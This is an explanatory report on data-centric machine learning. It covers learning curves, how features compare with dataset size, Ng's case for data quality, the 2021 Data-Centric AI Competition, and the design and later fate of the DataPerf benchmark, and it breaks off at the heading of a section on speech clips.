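# Features, Dataset Size and Data Quality: Data-Centric AI and the DataPerf Benchmark

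## Features, examples and learning curves

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to answer a question from examples that come with the correct answer. Developers use it to detect spam, estimate house prices, or wake a phone when its owner speaks a certain word. When such a system makes too many mistakes, its developers can change the program that does the learning, or they can improve the data by describing each example better, collecting more examples, or choosing and correcting the ones they already have.

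Data-centric AI is the practice of improving a system through its data while the model stays mostly fixed. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) surveys the field, and *DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a suite of benchmarks. In DataPerf's training-data tasks, every contestant gets the same model and the same features for each example, and may change only which examples the model learns from. Such results show how much a good choice of examples helps, but not how better features compare with more examples. Zha and colleagues note that the benchmark's selection task covers examples and not features.

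### The parts of the problem

One DataPerf task asks for a program that recognises five spoken English words: "episode", "job", "fifty", "route" and "restaurant". An example is one item in the dataset, here a short audio clip of a single word. Its label is the correct answer, which is one of the five words, or "unknown" for a clip of any other word. Software cut the clips from longer recordings, sometimes in the wrong place, so a clip may contain "weathe-" instead of "weather".

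A program can only calculate with numbers, so each clip has to be turned into a list of numbers, each of which is called a feature. A feature could be the clip's length, its loudness, or the energy in one frequency band during one hundredth of a second. For their features, Mazumder and colleagues used an embedding, which is a list of numbers produced by an already trained network. Their network turns each clip into 1,024 numbers. None of these has a plain meaning such as "loudness", but clips of the same word tend to get similar lists.

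The model is the formula that turns features into an answer. Here it combines two simple kinds of classifier. One, logistic regression, multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products for each of the six possible answers, and picks the answer with the highest total. Training sets the weights so that the answers agree with the labels in the training set, which in this task is limited to 25 or 60 clips from a pool of 13,932. The test set holds 733 clips of the five words, all of which people checked by listening, and 30,000 clips of other words. The model did not see any of these clips in training.

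With a test set like that, the share of correct answers means little, because a model that always answers "unknown" gets almost 98% of the clips right. A word's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of clips assigned to the word that contain it, and recall, the share of clips containing the word that the model assigned to it. DataPerf's speech task uses the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of all six answers with equal weight and runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The model that always answers "unknown" gets about 0.16.

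### The learning curve

A learning curve plots a model's test error against the number of training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as an average over many training sets of each size, since a single lucky or unlucky set of 25 clips can mislead. Their review finds that one formula often fits well:

error(n) = floor + a / n^b

Here n is the number of training examples. The error floor is the error that remains however many examples of the same kind one adds. The value of a sets the size of the extra error caused by having too few examples, and b sets how fast that error shrinks as n grows. Halving a/n^b takes four times as many examples if b is 1/2 and sixteen times as many if b is 1/4.

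Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, write the same curve as α + ηn^γ, where α is the floor, η is a and γ is −b. They report that b is typically 1/2 in theory. The intuition is that the error in the mean of n noisy measurements shrinks like 1/√n, and so does the error in a weight estimated from n examples. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), b rises to 1 when some setting of the model would make no errors. Measured curves of large neural networks often fall more slowly than 1/√n.

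Dougherty, Hua and Sima (2009), in *Performance of Feature Selection Methods*, split a classifier's expected error into three components, which help explain the floor.

- The lowest error that any classifier could reach with the given features, known as the Bayes error. In many accents "route" sounds exactly like "root", and there no model that works from the clip alone can tell them apart.
- The cost of a limited model. Logistic regression can only add up weighted features, so it misses any pattern that depends on two features in combination, unless someone supplies the combination as a feature of its own.
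- The cost of having only n examples from which to set the weights.

For a learning method that makes full use of its data, only the last of these vanishes as n grows. It corresponds to a/n^b, and the other two make up the floor. Better features and a better model can therefore lower the floor, but more clips of the same kind cannot. Cleaner test labels also lower it. If two in every hundred test clips carry the wrong label, a perfect model will show an error of 0.02, because its correct answers on those clips count as errors. Wrong labels in the training set, if they fall at random, act mostly like lost examples and so raise a/n^b.

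A feature can be a new measurement or a calculation on an existing one. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) shows that a calculation can never lower the Bayes error and may raise it. For instance, dropping the minus sign makes −2 and 2 identical, so a classifier can no longer separate them if they belonged to different classes. Keeping the original feature alongside the calculated one avoids this loss. An embedding of an audio clip therefore contains no information that the audio lacked. To distinguish "route" from "root" when they sound alike, a developer would need new information, such as the rest of the sentence.

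A calculated feature can still help a great deal by making the pattern simple enough to learn with a limited model or a small training set. In *Training Keyword Spotters with Limited and Synthesized Speech Data*, Lin, Kilgour and colleagues (2020) trained one model on sound frequencies and another on an embedding, using the same spoken-word data. The embedding cut the error from 11.3% to 4.7% with 3,220 examples, and from 2.6% to 2.3% with all 80,000. Nearly all of the benefit in that experiment came from a smaller a/n^b term, and very little from a lower floor.

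The formula does not hold for very small datasets, where a model can do no better than guess. Error begins its steady decline only after that, as *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) describes. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured curves for 28 learning methods on 265 datasets. About 14% of the curves clearly departed from the expected shape, either because error rose at some point as examples were added or because the curve did not flatten smoothly. These curves were concentrated in certain methods, making up about 2% of those for decision trees and 46% of those for quadratic discriminant analysis, a classical method. The floor is also hard to measure, because nobody trains on infinitely many examples. When Hoiem and colleagues refitted one curve a hundred times to slightly different measurements, the predicted error at the sizes they had tested stayed stable, but the estimate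 of the floor varied widely.

### Equivalent sample size

Features and examples both lower the error, so the effect of one can be measured in terms of the other. The equivalent sample size of an improvement is the number of extra ordinary examples that would have the same effect. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) take the improved system's performance at n examples, use the unimproved system's learning curve to find how many examples it needs to match that performance, and subtract n.

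In a hypothetical example, a model's error after training on n examples is 0.10 + 1/√n with features A and 0.05 + 1/√n with features B. The two curves have the same a and b, but B's floor is 0.05 lower.

| Examples (n) | Error with A | Error with B | Examples A needs to match B | B is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | about 44 | 1.8 times the data |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 400 | 4 times the data |
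| 225 | 0.167 | 0.117 | 3,600 | 16 times the data |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.10 | no number is enough | no finite amount |

At n = 100, B's error is 0.15. A reaches 0.15 only at n = 400, when 1/√n has fallen to 0.05. At n = 400, B's error is 0.10, which A approaches but never reaches. The gap in error between A and B is 0.05 in every row, but the number of extra clips A needs to match B grows from 19 at n = 25 to infinity at n = 400. Someone with 25 clips might reasonably collect another 19 and keep the old features, but someone with 400 can't match B's error by collecting more.

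By contrast, an improvement that shrinks a and leaves the floor alone has the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed factor, whatever the dataset size. Suppose features C give 0.10 + 0.5/√n. Using C then has the same effect as having four times the data at every n, because halving a and quadrupling n have the same effect on a/√n. Hoiem and colleagues found roughly this pattern for data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the existing images, such as mirrored or cropped ones. On a dataset of photographed scenes, augmentation had about the same effect as 1.8 times as many images at every size they tested. If b is 1/2, that amounts to cutting a by about a quarter.

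The number of extra examples an improvement is worth can also fall as the dataset grows. Geiping and colleagues tested a strong augmentation policy that distorts images in ways rarely seen in real ones. With 50,000 real images, it was worth another 100,000, but its value dropped quickly beyond that point. Simple mirroring was worth less at first but, according to their fitted curves, kept helping up to about 350,000 images. Augmentation is not a feature, but the same arithmetic applies to features, so a claim such as "this improvement is worth four times the data" is incomplete without the dataset size at which it was measured.

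### When extra features need extra examples

In the invented case, B beat A at every size because the two curves had the same a. But adding features often raises a, because each new feature adds at least one weight and the model has to estimate all its weights from the same n examples.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give an exact formula for a simple setting. A linear model predicts a number from p independent features, with weights that minimise the squared error on the training set. As long as p is at most n − 2, its expected squared error on new cases is

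L × (1 + p / (n − p − 1))

where L is the error that would remain if the weights were perfect. L consists of pure noise plus whatever the left-out features would have explained. When n is much larger than p, this is close to L + Lp/n, which is the learning curve again with a floor of L, a equal to Lp, and b equal to 1. An extra useful feature lowers L and raises p.

In a second invented case, a model with 5 features has L = 1.25, and a model with 25 features, including those 5, has L = 1.00.

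- At 50 examples the small model's error is 1.39 and the large model's is 2.04. The small model would do as badly as that with only 14 examples, so the 20 extra features have in effect thrown away 36 of the 50.
- At 106 examples the two models tie, at 1.31.
- At 126 examples the large model reaches 1.25, which is the small model's floor. From there on no amount of data lets the small model catch up.

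Between 106 and 126 examples, the extra features go from worthless to irreplaceable. Real cases are seldom so abrupt, and this one depends on a learning method with no protection against overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training set. Belkin and colleagues show that without protection, the error becomes infinite when the number of features p is about equal to the number of examples n, then falls again as p grows well beyond n. They also cite work in which a well-tuned penalty on large weights removes this peak in the error. The DataPerf speech task, with 1,024 features and at most 60 clips, is well past the peak.

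Accuracy improves with more features up to a point and then declines, an effect statisticians call peaking. *Classification and Error Estimation for Discrete Data* traces the effect to a 1968 analysis by G. F. Hughes, in which the best complexity of a classifier rose with the number of examples. The effect remains a practical problem. *Contextual stochastic optimization using learned feature representations* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,000 training examples and four factors that drive customer demand. Adding more irrelevant variables made the factors harder to recover, especially for methods that worked on the original features.

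There is no general rule for how many features a given number of examples can support. In simulations that Dougherty and colleagues describe, a linear classifier with nearly independent features did best with very few features when it had fewer than 30 examples, and could use all 30 features once it had more than about 90 examples. When the features were strongly correlated, the best number was 8 even with 200 examples. For a classifier that copies the majority label of the three most similar training examples, the best number was 9 features with 100 examples and 10 with 5,000.

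## The case for more data and the case for better data

Banko and Brill (2001), two Microsoft researchers, wanted to build a better grammar checker. They could adjust a standard learning algorithm, invent a new one, or build more sophisticated features. All three options seemed likely to take a lot of work, so in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* they first gave existing algorithms far more data to see what would happen. Their result became a classic argument for larger datasets. The data-centric AI movement, which took its name twenty years later, started from problems where more data is hard to get.

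### Dataset size, 2001 to 2017

The checker had to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". The task needed no hand labelling, because well-edited text already contains the right word. The researchers hid the word and trained an algorithm to restore it, mostly using the neighbouring words and their parts of speech as features. Earlier work on the problem had used training texts of about a million words or less. Banko and Brill collected a billion words and trained four algorithms on larger and larger portions of them. Accuracy, averaged over ten sets of confusable words, rose by roughly the same amount each time the training text grew tenfold, up to a billion words.

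Banko and Brill's companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, compared five algorithms. The worst algorithm trained on about 20 million words beat the best trained on one million. The simplest algorithm only counted which of the confusable words had appeared most often next to the same neighbours. It was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, much like the five-feature model in the invented example above.

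They also examined a sample of the errors that one algorithm still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a useful clue that was absent from the training data, so more text could help. In 42%, the features were not enough to determine the right word. In "It's like you're king of the hill", for example, the words around "you're" would fit "your" almost as well. Banko and Brill concluded that more data would not fix these errors without better features.

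The result also depended on correct labels. In another experiment, Banko and Brill trained ten classifiers on a million correctly labelled words, used them to label more text, and kept only the cases where all ten gave the same label. For "then" and "than", adding 100 million words labelled this way raised accuracy from 96.2% to 97.2%, but adding 500 million lowered it to 95.9%. When they kept every machine-made label, accuracy with 500 million words dropped to 76.0%. A billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8%. Correct labels are expensive for most tasks. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word text would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million, at $10 an hour.

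In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) drew on experience at Google to argue that in speech recognition and translation, "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models". They reasoned that much of language consists of phrases that are rare individually but common taken together, so a system that has memorised billions of phrases will handle more of them than one with a few general rules. They preferred a trillion words of unfiltered web text, spelling mistakes included, to a clean collection a million times smaller.

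"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" argues its case without new experiments, but it cites one in which more data made a sudden difference. A program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs gave poor results with thousands of photographs to draw on and good results with millions. Halevy and colleagues also set two conditions on their argument. The simple models they praised had millions of features, one for each specific phrase, so the number of features grew with the data. Translation and transcription have huge training sets because people do this work every day anyway, whereas tasks that need expert labelling have no such supply.

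In computer vision, *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) used 300 million images, compared with about one million in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Software had labelled the 300 million images, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. The researchers trained a network on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images and then adapted it to other tasks, such as locating objects in photographs. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tripling added a similar amount. On a standard object-detection test, the network scored 36.7 out of 100 after training on the 300 million images and 34.3 after training on ImageNet, a gain of 2.4 points from about 250 times as many images. The object-detection examples stayed the same, so the extra images helped by giving the network better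 features.

The broadest measurements came from the Chinese technology company Baidu. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) studied four fields, roughly doubling the training set at each step over a hundredfold to thousandfold range and searching for the best network at each size. Once there was enough data to do better than guessing, error in every field followed a/n^b, where n is the size of the training set and a and b are constants, and none of the curves reached a floor. The last column below is calculated from b and assumes that the curve continues in the same way.

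| Task | b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting images into 1,000 categories | 0.309 | about 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | about 10 times as much |
| German-to-English translation | 0.128 | about 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | 0.0656 | about 39,000 times as much |

The error curves kept falling with more data only if the networks grew too. A speech network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million weights stopped at around 860 hours.

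Hestness and colleagues also found that better network designs and training methods lowered a but left b almost unchanged. In the terms of the previous section, such an improvement is worth a fixed multiple of the data, and the multiple is larger when the curve is flatter. For predicting the next character of a text, where b is about 0.094, a different training method cut the error by about 5%, which is worth about 1.7 times the data. In speech recognition, the same 5% would be worth only about 1.2 times the data. When the curve is flat, adding data brings a predictable but small gain, and other improvements look valuable by comparison. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed b, and suggested that future work look at filtering and other ways of handling the data.

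The networks in these studies are long out of date, and developers have since trained on far more than a billion words. The approach the studies supported later produced large language models. Zha and colleagues point out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, differed little in design from its predecessor GPT-2 but was larger and was trained on a much larger, high-quality dataset.

### Ng's argument for small datasets

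Andrew Ng had led Google Brain and been chief scientist at Baidu before he founded Landing AI, which sells software for inspecting products by camera. On 24 March 2021 he gave a talk urging developers to become "data-centric". In a letter published the same day, *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, he wrote that AI systems consist of code and data, and that researchers had spent decades improving the code while holding the data fixed. He argued that teams would make faster progress on many applications, especially those with fewer than 10,000 examples, by improving the data.

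Ng's main evidence came from a steel plant that used cameras to find 39 types of defect. In *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (2021), he says the plant's system was 76% accurate and the plant wanted 90%. Teams spent months on the model without any improvement. Then one of his engineers worked on the data for about two weeks and got accuracy above 90%. *Comparison of Improvements to Code and to Data* (1cademy, 2021), a set of study notes, gives the gain as 16.9%, against zero from the model work. *Data-centric workflow increases inspection accuracy by more than 20%* (Landing AI, 2021) gives the starting accuracy as 70% to 80%. The 16.9% gain is consistent with Landing AI's "more than 20%" if the 16.9 is in percentage points, since 16.9 points on a base of 76% is a relative gain of about 22%.

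One fault was in the labels for specks of lubricant on the steel. About 30 of the roughly 10,000 images showed this defect, and two people had marked it by drawing rectangles in different ways. Either method was reasonable, but using both gave the system contradictory examples. Once somebody noticed, the plant resolved the inconsistency in two days.

The story is good evidence that a team can spend months on a model when the problem is in the labels, but weaker evidence of how much fixing labels helps. Thirty images cannot account for a gain of 17 points, so most of it must have come from other changes. If the engineer also made the test labels consistent, part of the gain came from fairer scoring. The person telling the story also sells tools for this kind of work.

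Ng concentrates on small datasets because noise can average out in large ones. When he built systems for consumer internet companies, he had a hundred million images and could train on noisy data. Outside that industry he often had only 50 or 100, so a few inconsistent labels made up a large share of the training data for a category.

Ng supports this with a result from learning theory. Suppose a factory inspects pills for scratches, and its inspectors disagree about how long a scratch makes a pill defective. With inconsistent labels, error above the floor falls like 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled examples. If everyone agrees that any scratch over 2.5 millimetres is a defect, the system only has to locate one cut-off, and its error falls like 1/n. If the constant a is 1 in both cases, 50 consistent examples leave an error of 0.02, and it would take 2,500 inconsistent ones to bring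 the excess error down that far. The comparison assumes that the model can express the rule, that the features contain the scratch length, and that the factory is free to choose the rule. Ng describes choosing the rule as redefining the objective, and part of the gain comes from making the task easier. A hospital diagnosing tumours can't do the same, because agreeing on a definition doesn't change whether a tumour is benign.

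Ng also makes an economic argument. In remarks reported by MIT Sloan, he said every factory makes something different, so each may need its own model. He saw tens of thousands of possible projects worth $1 million to $5 million each, but could not hire 10,000 machine learning engineers to do them. Inspectors at a steel plant are unlikely to design a new neural network, but they know what a defect looks like and can label it consistently.

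Bad data does more harm in medicine and other high-stakes fields. Zha and colleagues warn that neglecting data quality can lead to "data cascades", in which a flaw in the data causes later problems such as lower accuracy and lasting bias. The term comes from a 2021 paper by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues. Collecting more data in the same way does not stop a cascade. If a clinic's camera is badly set up, for example, taking more photographs with it will repeat the same fault.

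### The 2021 competition

Ng then turned the argument into a contest, the Data-Centric AI Competition, which he announced in his letter *Ready, Set, Improve the Data!*. Entrants had to produce the best dataset for recognising handwritten Roman numerals, whereas in most machine learning competitions they are given a dataset and have to build the best model. Landing AI and DeepLearning.AI, Ng's teaching company, ran the contest, and Analytics India Magazine's *Andrew Ng Launches Data-Centric AI Competition* gives its dates as 17 June to 4 September 2021.

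Entrants all started from the same noisy collection of images. They could not change the network, but they could remove images, correct labels, and add new examples or altered copies, up to a limit on dataset size. The organisers received 2,500 submissions. According to Mazumder and colleagues, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, closing about five-sixths of the gap to human performance, which was 90.2%.

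The organisers had expected entrants to do best by finding and repairing wrong labels, but selecting and augmenting images worked better. Successful entrants tended to pick a set of good images, make altered copies, train the network, and look at what it got wrong. They then went back to the chosen images to find groups with similar mistakes. Other tactics that worked included writing explicit rules for confusing numerals, evening out the number of images per numeral, and enhancing images of rare kinds. Selecting and augmenting images probably worked better because repairing labels can only undo mistakes already in the set, whereas new and altered images can show the network ways of writing a numeral that the set lacked.

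The competition showed that changing only the data can greatly improve a fixed network's performance, but it did not separate better data from more data. Entrants could add images as well as improve them, so the 21.4-point gain combines the effects of curation and size. The organisers had also deliberately made the starting set noisy, which left more room for improvement than a carefully made dataset would. And the best of 2,500 submissions may be well above what a typical team would achieve.

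Running the contest also took a lot of computing power, because the organisers had to train the network on each submitted dataset. DataPerf, which grew out of the competition, gives contestants tools for scoring their choices on their own computers.

### What counts as data-centric

Zha and colleagues collected several definitions of data-centric AI and concluded that its scope was still ambiguous. Ng defines it as "the discipline of systematically engineering the data used to build an AI ...". This clearly covers labels and the choice of examples, but it is less clear whether it covers features. Feature engineering, which means building new features by hand or by rule from the recorded ones, changes the data that a model receives. It is also done in code, so it could fall on either side of Ng's division of AI into code and data.

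Several authors count work on features as data-centric. Zha and colleagues list extracting and selecting features among the field's tasks, next to cleaning and labelling. According to Stanford HAI's *Data-Centric AI* (2022), James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, includes which features matter among the data questions a developer should ask at the outset. Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues go furthest in *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data* (2024), calling the usual comparisons of models for tables "model-centric" because these put every dataset through the same standard preparation. In practice, analysts build features to suit each table, and Tschalzev and colleagues found that doing so changed the ranking of the models considerably.

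Others exclude feature engineering from data-centric AI. ST Engineering, a Singapore technology group, considers the data-centric approach most relevant to images, video, text and voice, and treats feature engineering as the usual way to improve results on structured data. Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of data people work with. A neural network that works on images learns its own features, so the people using it can mostly improve only the examples and labels. With tables, someone often builds the features before training.

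In his slides *The Data-centric AI Approach*, Ng tells developers to improve the images as well as the labels. *Imaging Systems for Data-Centric AI Development* recommends changing the lighting so that a defect shows up clearly. Better lighting adds new information, so it can lower the Bayes error.

From here on, this report uses "data-centric" broadly, for any attempt to improve results through better features, more examples, or better-chosen or corrected examples while the model and training procedure stay fixed. "Curation" means only choosing, correcting and filtering examples. Improving features and adding examples are therefore rival data-centric approaches. Holding the model fixed also makes results easier to interpret. As the machine learning author Sebastian Raschka notes, when someone changes the model and data together, it is hard to tell which change helped.

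### Old practice under a new name

After Ng's talk, many practitioners asked what was new. A writer at Data Science Central who normally found Ng easy to follow admitted that the shift from model-centric to data-centric was "not fully clear". Zha and colleagues concede that some of the field's topics are old and that researchers have studied feature selection for decades. Earlier papers had also called for more attention to data. In 2001 Banko and Brill urged their field to put more effort into enlarging training collections and less into comparing algorithms on small ones. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they wanted to move the discussion from models to data.

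Ng agrees that experienced developers had long done this work by intuition, but he sees that as the problem, since finding the steel plant's inconsistent labels depended on the skill or luck of one engineer. He proposes a routine in which two people independently label the same sample of images and the team looks for cases where they disagree. A majority vote would hide the disagreement, so the team rewrites its labelling instructions and repeats the exercise until the two agree. Zou similarly calls building datasets an "artisanal" process that ought to become an engineering discipline.

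Ng answered the old joke that 80% of machine learning is data cleaning by saying that ensuring data quality must then be the important work of a machine learning team. Critics can accept that claim about priorities and still see nothing new in the techniques. The stronger reply is that few people had measured the techniques in a comparable way. Zou, Ce Zhang of ETH Zurich and their colleagues released DCBench around the end of 2021. In its puzzles, users have to find the smallest dataset that can train a model, clean a dataset on a limited budget, or find the groups of examples on which a trained model fails. Zou described the puzzles as among the first benchmarks for data-centric problems.

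## What DataPerf holds fixed and what it varies

DataPerf is a larger attempt than DCBench to compare data techniques, with a public contest for each task. It belongs to MLCommons, a consortium of companies, universities and non-profit groups. MLCommons began in 2018 with MLPerf, a set of tests that compare how fast computer systems train and run machine learning models. DataPerf's founders wanted a similar benchmark for datasets.

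Mazumder and colleagues published their plan as a preprint in July 2022. They came from 15 organisations, including Harvard, ETH Zurich, Stanford, Google, Meta and two of Ng's companies. According to MLCommons, the first contests ran from 30 March to 26 May 2023. The full paper appeared that December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

MLCommons lists different organisers for each of the four contests about training data. Mark Mazumder and Colby Banbury of Harvard organised the speech task, and Coactive AI organised a similar task with images. ETH Zurich ran the task on correcting wrong labels, and researchers from Stanford and Meta ran one on buying data. A fifth contest, Adversarial Nibbler, gathered test cases for image generators and provides no evidence about training data.

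### Benchmarks, challenges and leaderboards

A benchmark is a task with a metric and a set of rules. A challenge is a public contest to get the best result on a benchmark before a deadline. A leaderboard is the public ranking of the results. The speech challenge ended in May 2023, but researchers can use the speech benchmark for as long as its data and code remain available. Mazumder and colleagues stored a version of the code that will not change for this purpose.

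All the contests ran on Dynabench, a website that received the entries, scored them and displayed the leaderboards. *Introducing Dynabench* (Meta AI, 2020) describes the site's original purpose, which was to have people try to write examples that fool a model. Researchers could then use those examples to test the model or train a better one. MLCommons later took over the site and extended it to other kinds of benchmark.

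The 2022 plan was much broader than the contests that followed. It had six types of benchmark: building a training set, building a test set, selecting examples from a pool, finding wrong labels, estimating what a dataset is worth before buying it, and finding groups of examples on which a model fails. Each type would eventually cover several applications, such as images, speech and text. Mazumder and colleagues hoped for a "data ratchet", in which harder test sets would push people to build better training sets, and the better-trained models would show where the tests were too easy. In the 2023 training-data tasks, contestants worked on training data while the test sets stayed the same, so only half of the ratchet was present.

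### One entry from start to score

A contestant in the speech challenge would go through these steps:

1. Download the pool of clips for each of three languages. The Portuguese pool has 7,474 clips and the Indonesian one 2,185, against nearly 14,000 in English. Every clip has an identifier and comes with its embedding.
2. Choose at most 25 or at most 60 clips per language, by any method. With five target words and an "unknown" category, a set of 25 has only about four clips for each answer.
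3. Score the choice on their own computer with the organisers' script, and revise it as often as they like.
4. Send the list of identifiers to Dynabench. The server looks up the embeddings, trains the fixed model ten times from ten random starting points, and calculates a macro F1 score for each on the held-out clips.

Contestants can only list existing clips. They can't record new ones or make altered copies, as entrants in the 2021 competition could with images. The 2022 plan had asked for the fewest possible clips, which would have mixed two goals, a small set and a good score. With a fixed limit, all contestants can use the same number of clips, so a higher score means a better choice. Training ten times also keeps a single lucky run from deciding the ranking.

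In DataPerf's *Training Set Cleaning* task, contestants submit a ranking of every example in a training set that contains wrong labels. The organisers then correct the labels one at a time in that order and test the model after each correction. A good ranking puts the most damaging errors first.

In the buying task, contestants submit a purchase plan. Mazumder and colleagues' project page describes five separate simulated markets, each with several sellers and one buyer with a limited budget. The buyer sees each seller's prices and some summary information, but not the data itself, and decides how many examples to buy from each. The server trains a model on the pooled purchases and tests it on the buyer's own data.

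| Task | What stays fixed | What the contestant decides | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting speech clips | The pool, the 1,024-number embeddings, the model and the test clips | Which 25 or 60 clips to train on | Macro F1, averaged over three languages |
| Selecting images | The pool, the image embeddings, the model and the test images | Which images to train on for "cupcake", "hawk" and "sushi" | Mean F1 over the three categories |
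| Correcting labels | The images, their 2,048-number embeddings, the model and the test images | The order in which to check the labels | Share of labels checked before the model reaches 95% of the accuracy it would have with clean labels (lower is better) |
| Buying data | The sellers' data and prices, the budget and the model | How many examples to buy from each seller | Accuracy on the buyer's data |

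The embeddings in the label-correction task come from ResNet50, a widely used image network. For the image-selection task, the project page lists the score as mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the right images above the wrong ones. However, MLCommons reported the winners' results as mean F1.

Constraints on the number of examples differ by task. The selection tasks set an upper limit. The label-correction task keeps the training set the same size and scores contestants on the number of corrections. Contestants can trade quantity against quality only in the buying task, where they choose between many cheap examples and fewer expensive ones.

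### Why the features are fixed

DataPerf fixes the features partly to reduce computing, since training a network on every entry had made the 2021 competition expensive to run. If a large network has already turned each clip or image into a list of numbers, the server only has to fit a small classifier, which takes little computing. This matters most for label correction, where the server trains a new model after each fix.

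Fixing the embedding also makes teams' scores comparable. If one team chose better clips and another used a better embedding, their scores would not show which clips were better.

Fixed embeddings also help methods carry over from one kind of data to another. A program that picks out examples with unusual embeddings works on lists of numbers, so it can run on speech as easily as on images. A method that relied on mirroring or cropping pictures would have no obvious use for sound. Mazumder and colleagues wanted contestants to be able to enter the same algorithm in several applications to show that it was general.

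Because DataPerf uses only one embedding per task, it cannot show how much better features would help. Measuring that would require scoring the same 60 clips with two different embeddings, then finding how many extra clips the weaker embedding needs to match the stronger one. The experiment by Lin and colleagues on spoken words suggests that the effect may be large.

The fixed features also affect how well a method for selecting examples scores. The winner of the image-selection task, Paolo Climaco of the University of Bonn, chose training images that were far apart in the space of embeddings. With a different embedding, other images would be far apart, and the same method might do better or worse. The measured benefit of a selection method is therefore specific to those features and that small classifier. It could differ for a large network that learns its own features from the chosen examples.

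The small training sets are also a little misleading. Twenty-five clips are enough to train a useful classifier only because another network had already learned how to represent spoken words from many other recordings, which DataPerf does not count towards the limit. A team without such a network would have to start from raw sound and would need far more than 25 clips.

In DataPerf's speech task, the embedding and the classifier set a minimum error that no choice of training clips can lower. If the embedding gives two words nearly the same numbers, the classifier will confuse them whichever 60 clips it learns from. *Data-centric ML benchmarking* (Mattson and Paritosh, 2023), which announced the contests for Google, claims that the training data sets the highest quality a system can reach and that the model only determines how much of that quality it achieves. This is a fair description if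 "data" includes the features, but not within the speech task.

The speech benchmark can still be used to compare curation with dataset size. A researcher could draw random sets of 25, 50, 100 or more clips from the pool, score them with the organisers' script, and find how many random clips it takes to match the score of 25 chosen ones. That number would be the equivalent sample size of a good selection, for this model and these features. The contest's two size limits give only two points on the curve of score against size.

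### The planned Closed Division

The 2023 speech contest scored lists of clips, not the methods that produced them. A contestant could listen to hundreds of clips and pick the clearest, which may give a good list of 60 clips but wouldn't help someone with a million clips in another language. Contestants could also keep adjusting a list until it did well on the public test set, without finding a better way to choose clips.

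Mazumder and colleagues foresaw both problems and planned two divisions. The Open Division would accept any method, including manual work, and would suit companies that did not want to publish their code. In the Closed Division, contestants would submit the program that makes the choice for the organisers to run, and methods with a manual step would not qualify.

The test would also use hidden training data. Most machine learning contests hide the test examples to check that a trained model works on cases it has not seen. For a selection program, the equivalent is a pool of examples it has not seen. The speech server would give the program a new pool with different target words, possibly in a different language, then train the fixed model on the examples it selected. A program that had only learned which English clips scored well would have no advantage. The organisers planned a similar test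 for label correction, with several hidden tasks and an average score.

The 2023 contests show why this would have been useful. In the buying task, one of the two winning teams submitted repeatedly to Dynabench to find one seller to spend the whole budget on. MLCommons accepted the result because the rules allowed it, but called the approach impractical, since a real buyer cannot try out every seller's data before paying. In the label-correction task, the winning company, Akridata, did not publish its code, so other researchers cannot easily run its method on new data.

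The organisers and contestants also overlapped. Jonas Mueller, who led the winning speech team from the software company Cleanlab, co-wrote the DataPerf paper. MLCommons credits the speech task to Mazumder and Banbury, and there is no sign that Mueller had an unfair advantage, though a hidden pool would have removed any doubt.

### After 2023

When MLCommons announced the winners, it said that details of the 2024 challenges were "coming soon". Shortly after the NeurIPS paper, MLCommons merged the DataPerf and Dynabench groups into a working group on data-centric machine learning research. It said the new group would keep hosting the existing challenges, and named new partners, including NASA and Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects and publishes copies of web pages.

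The merged group's plans moved towards the data used to train large language models. In mid-2025, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* listed the group's goals, which included measuring and improving the quality of Common Crawl's data with help from human annotators. Safety and science were possible subjects for new challenges. The group still needed a "sustainable funding model for ongoing research", which may help explain why the contests did not continue.

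One result of this later work is Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a dataset for testing programs that identify the language of a web page. MLCommons helped build the website where volunteers labelled the text. The dataset covers 109 languages and took nearly two years to make. It concerns the quality of web data, but it is a test set, not a contest in choosing training examples.

The training-data contests appear to have run only once. In April 2026, the project page still listed only the 2023 challenges and directed contestants to Dynabench for entries and rankings. Mazumder and colleagues had written in their paper that MLCommons would maintain the suite for the long term, but by June 2026 the MLCommons home page described the organisation's work on datasets and data tools without mentioning DataPerf. The code and task descriptions remain public, so researchers can still run the tasks,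 but the published rankings compare methods from 2023.

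## Choosing examples under a limit on number or price

In three of the 2023 contests, entrants chose training examples under a limit, which was a number of examples for speech and images and a sum of money for the buying task. The organisers fixed the model and the features, so any difference between two scores must come from the examples or from luck. The scores can therefore show roughly how many extra examples a good choice is worth, if there is a suitable baseline.

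### Speech clips

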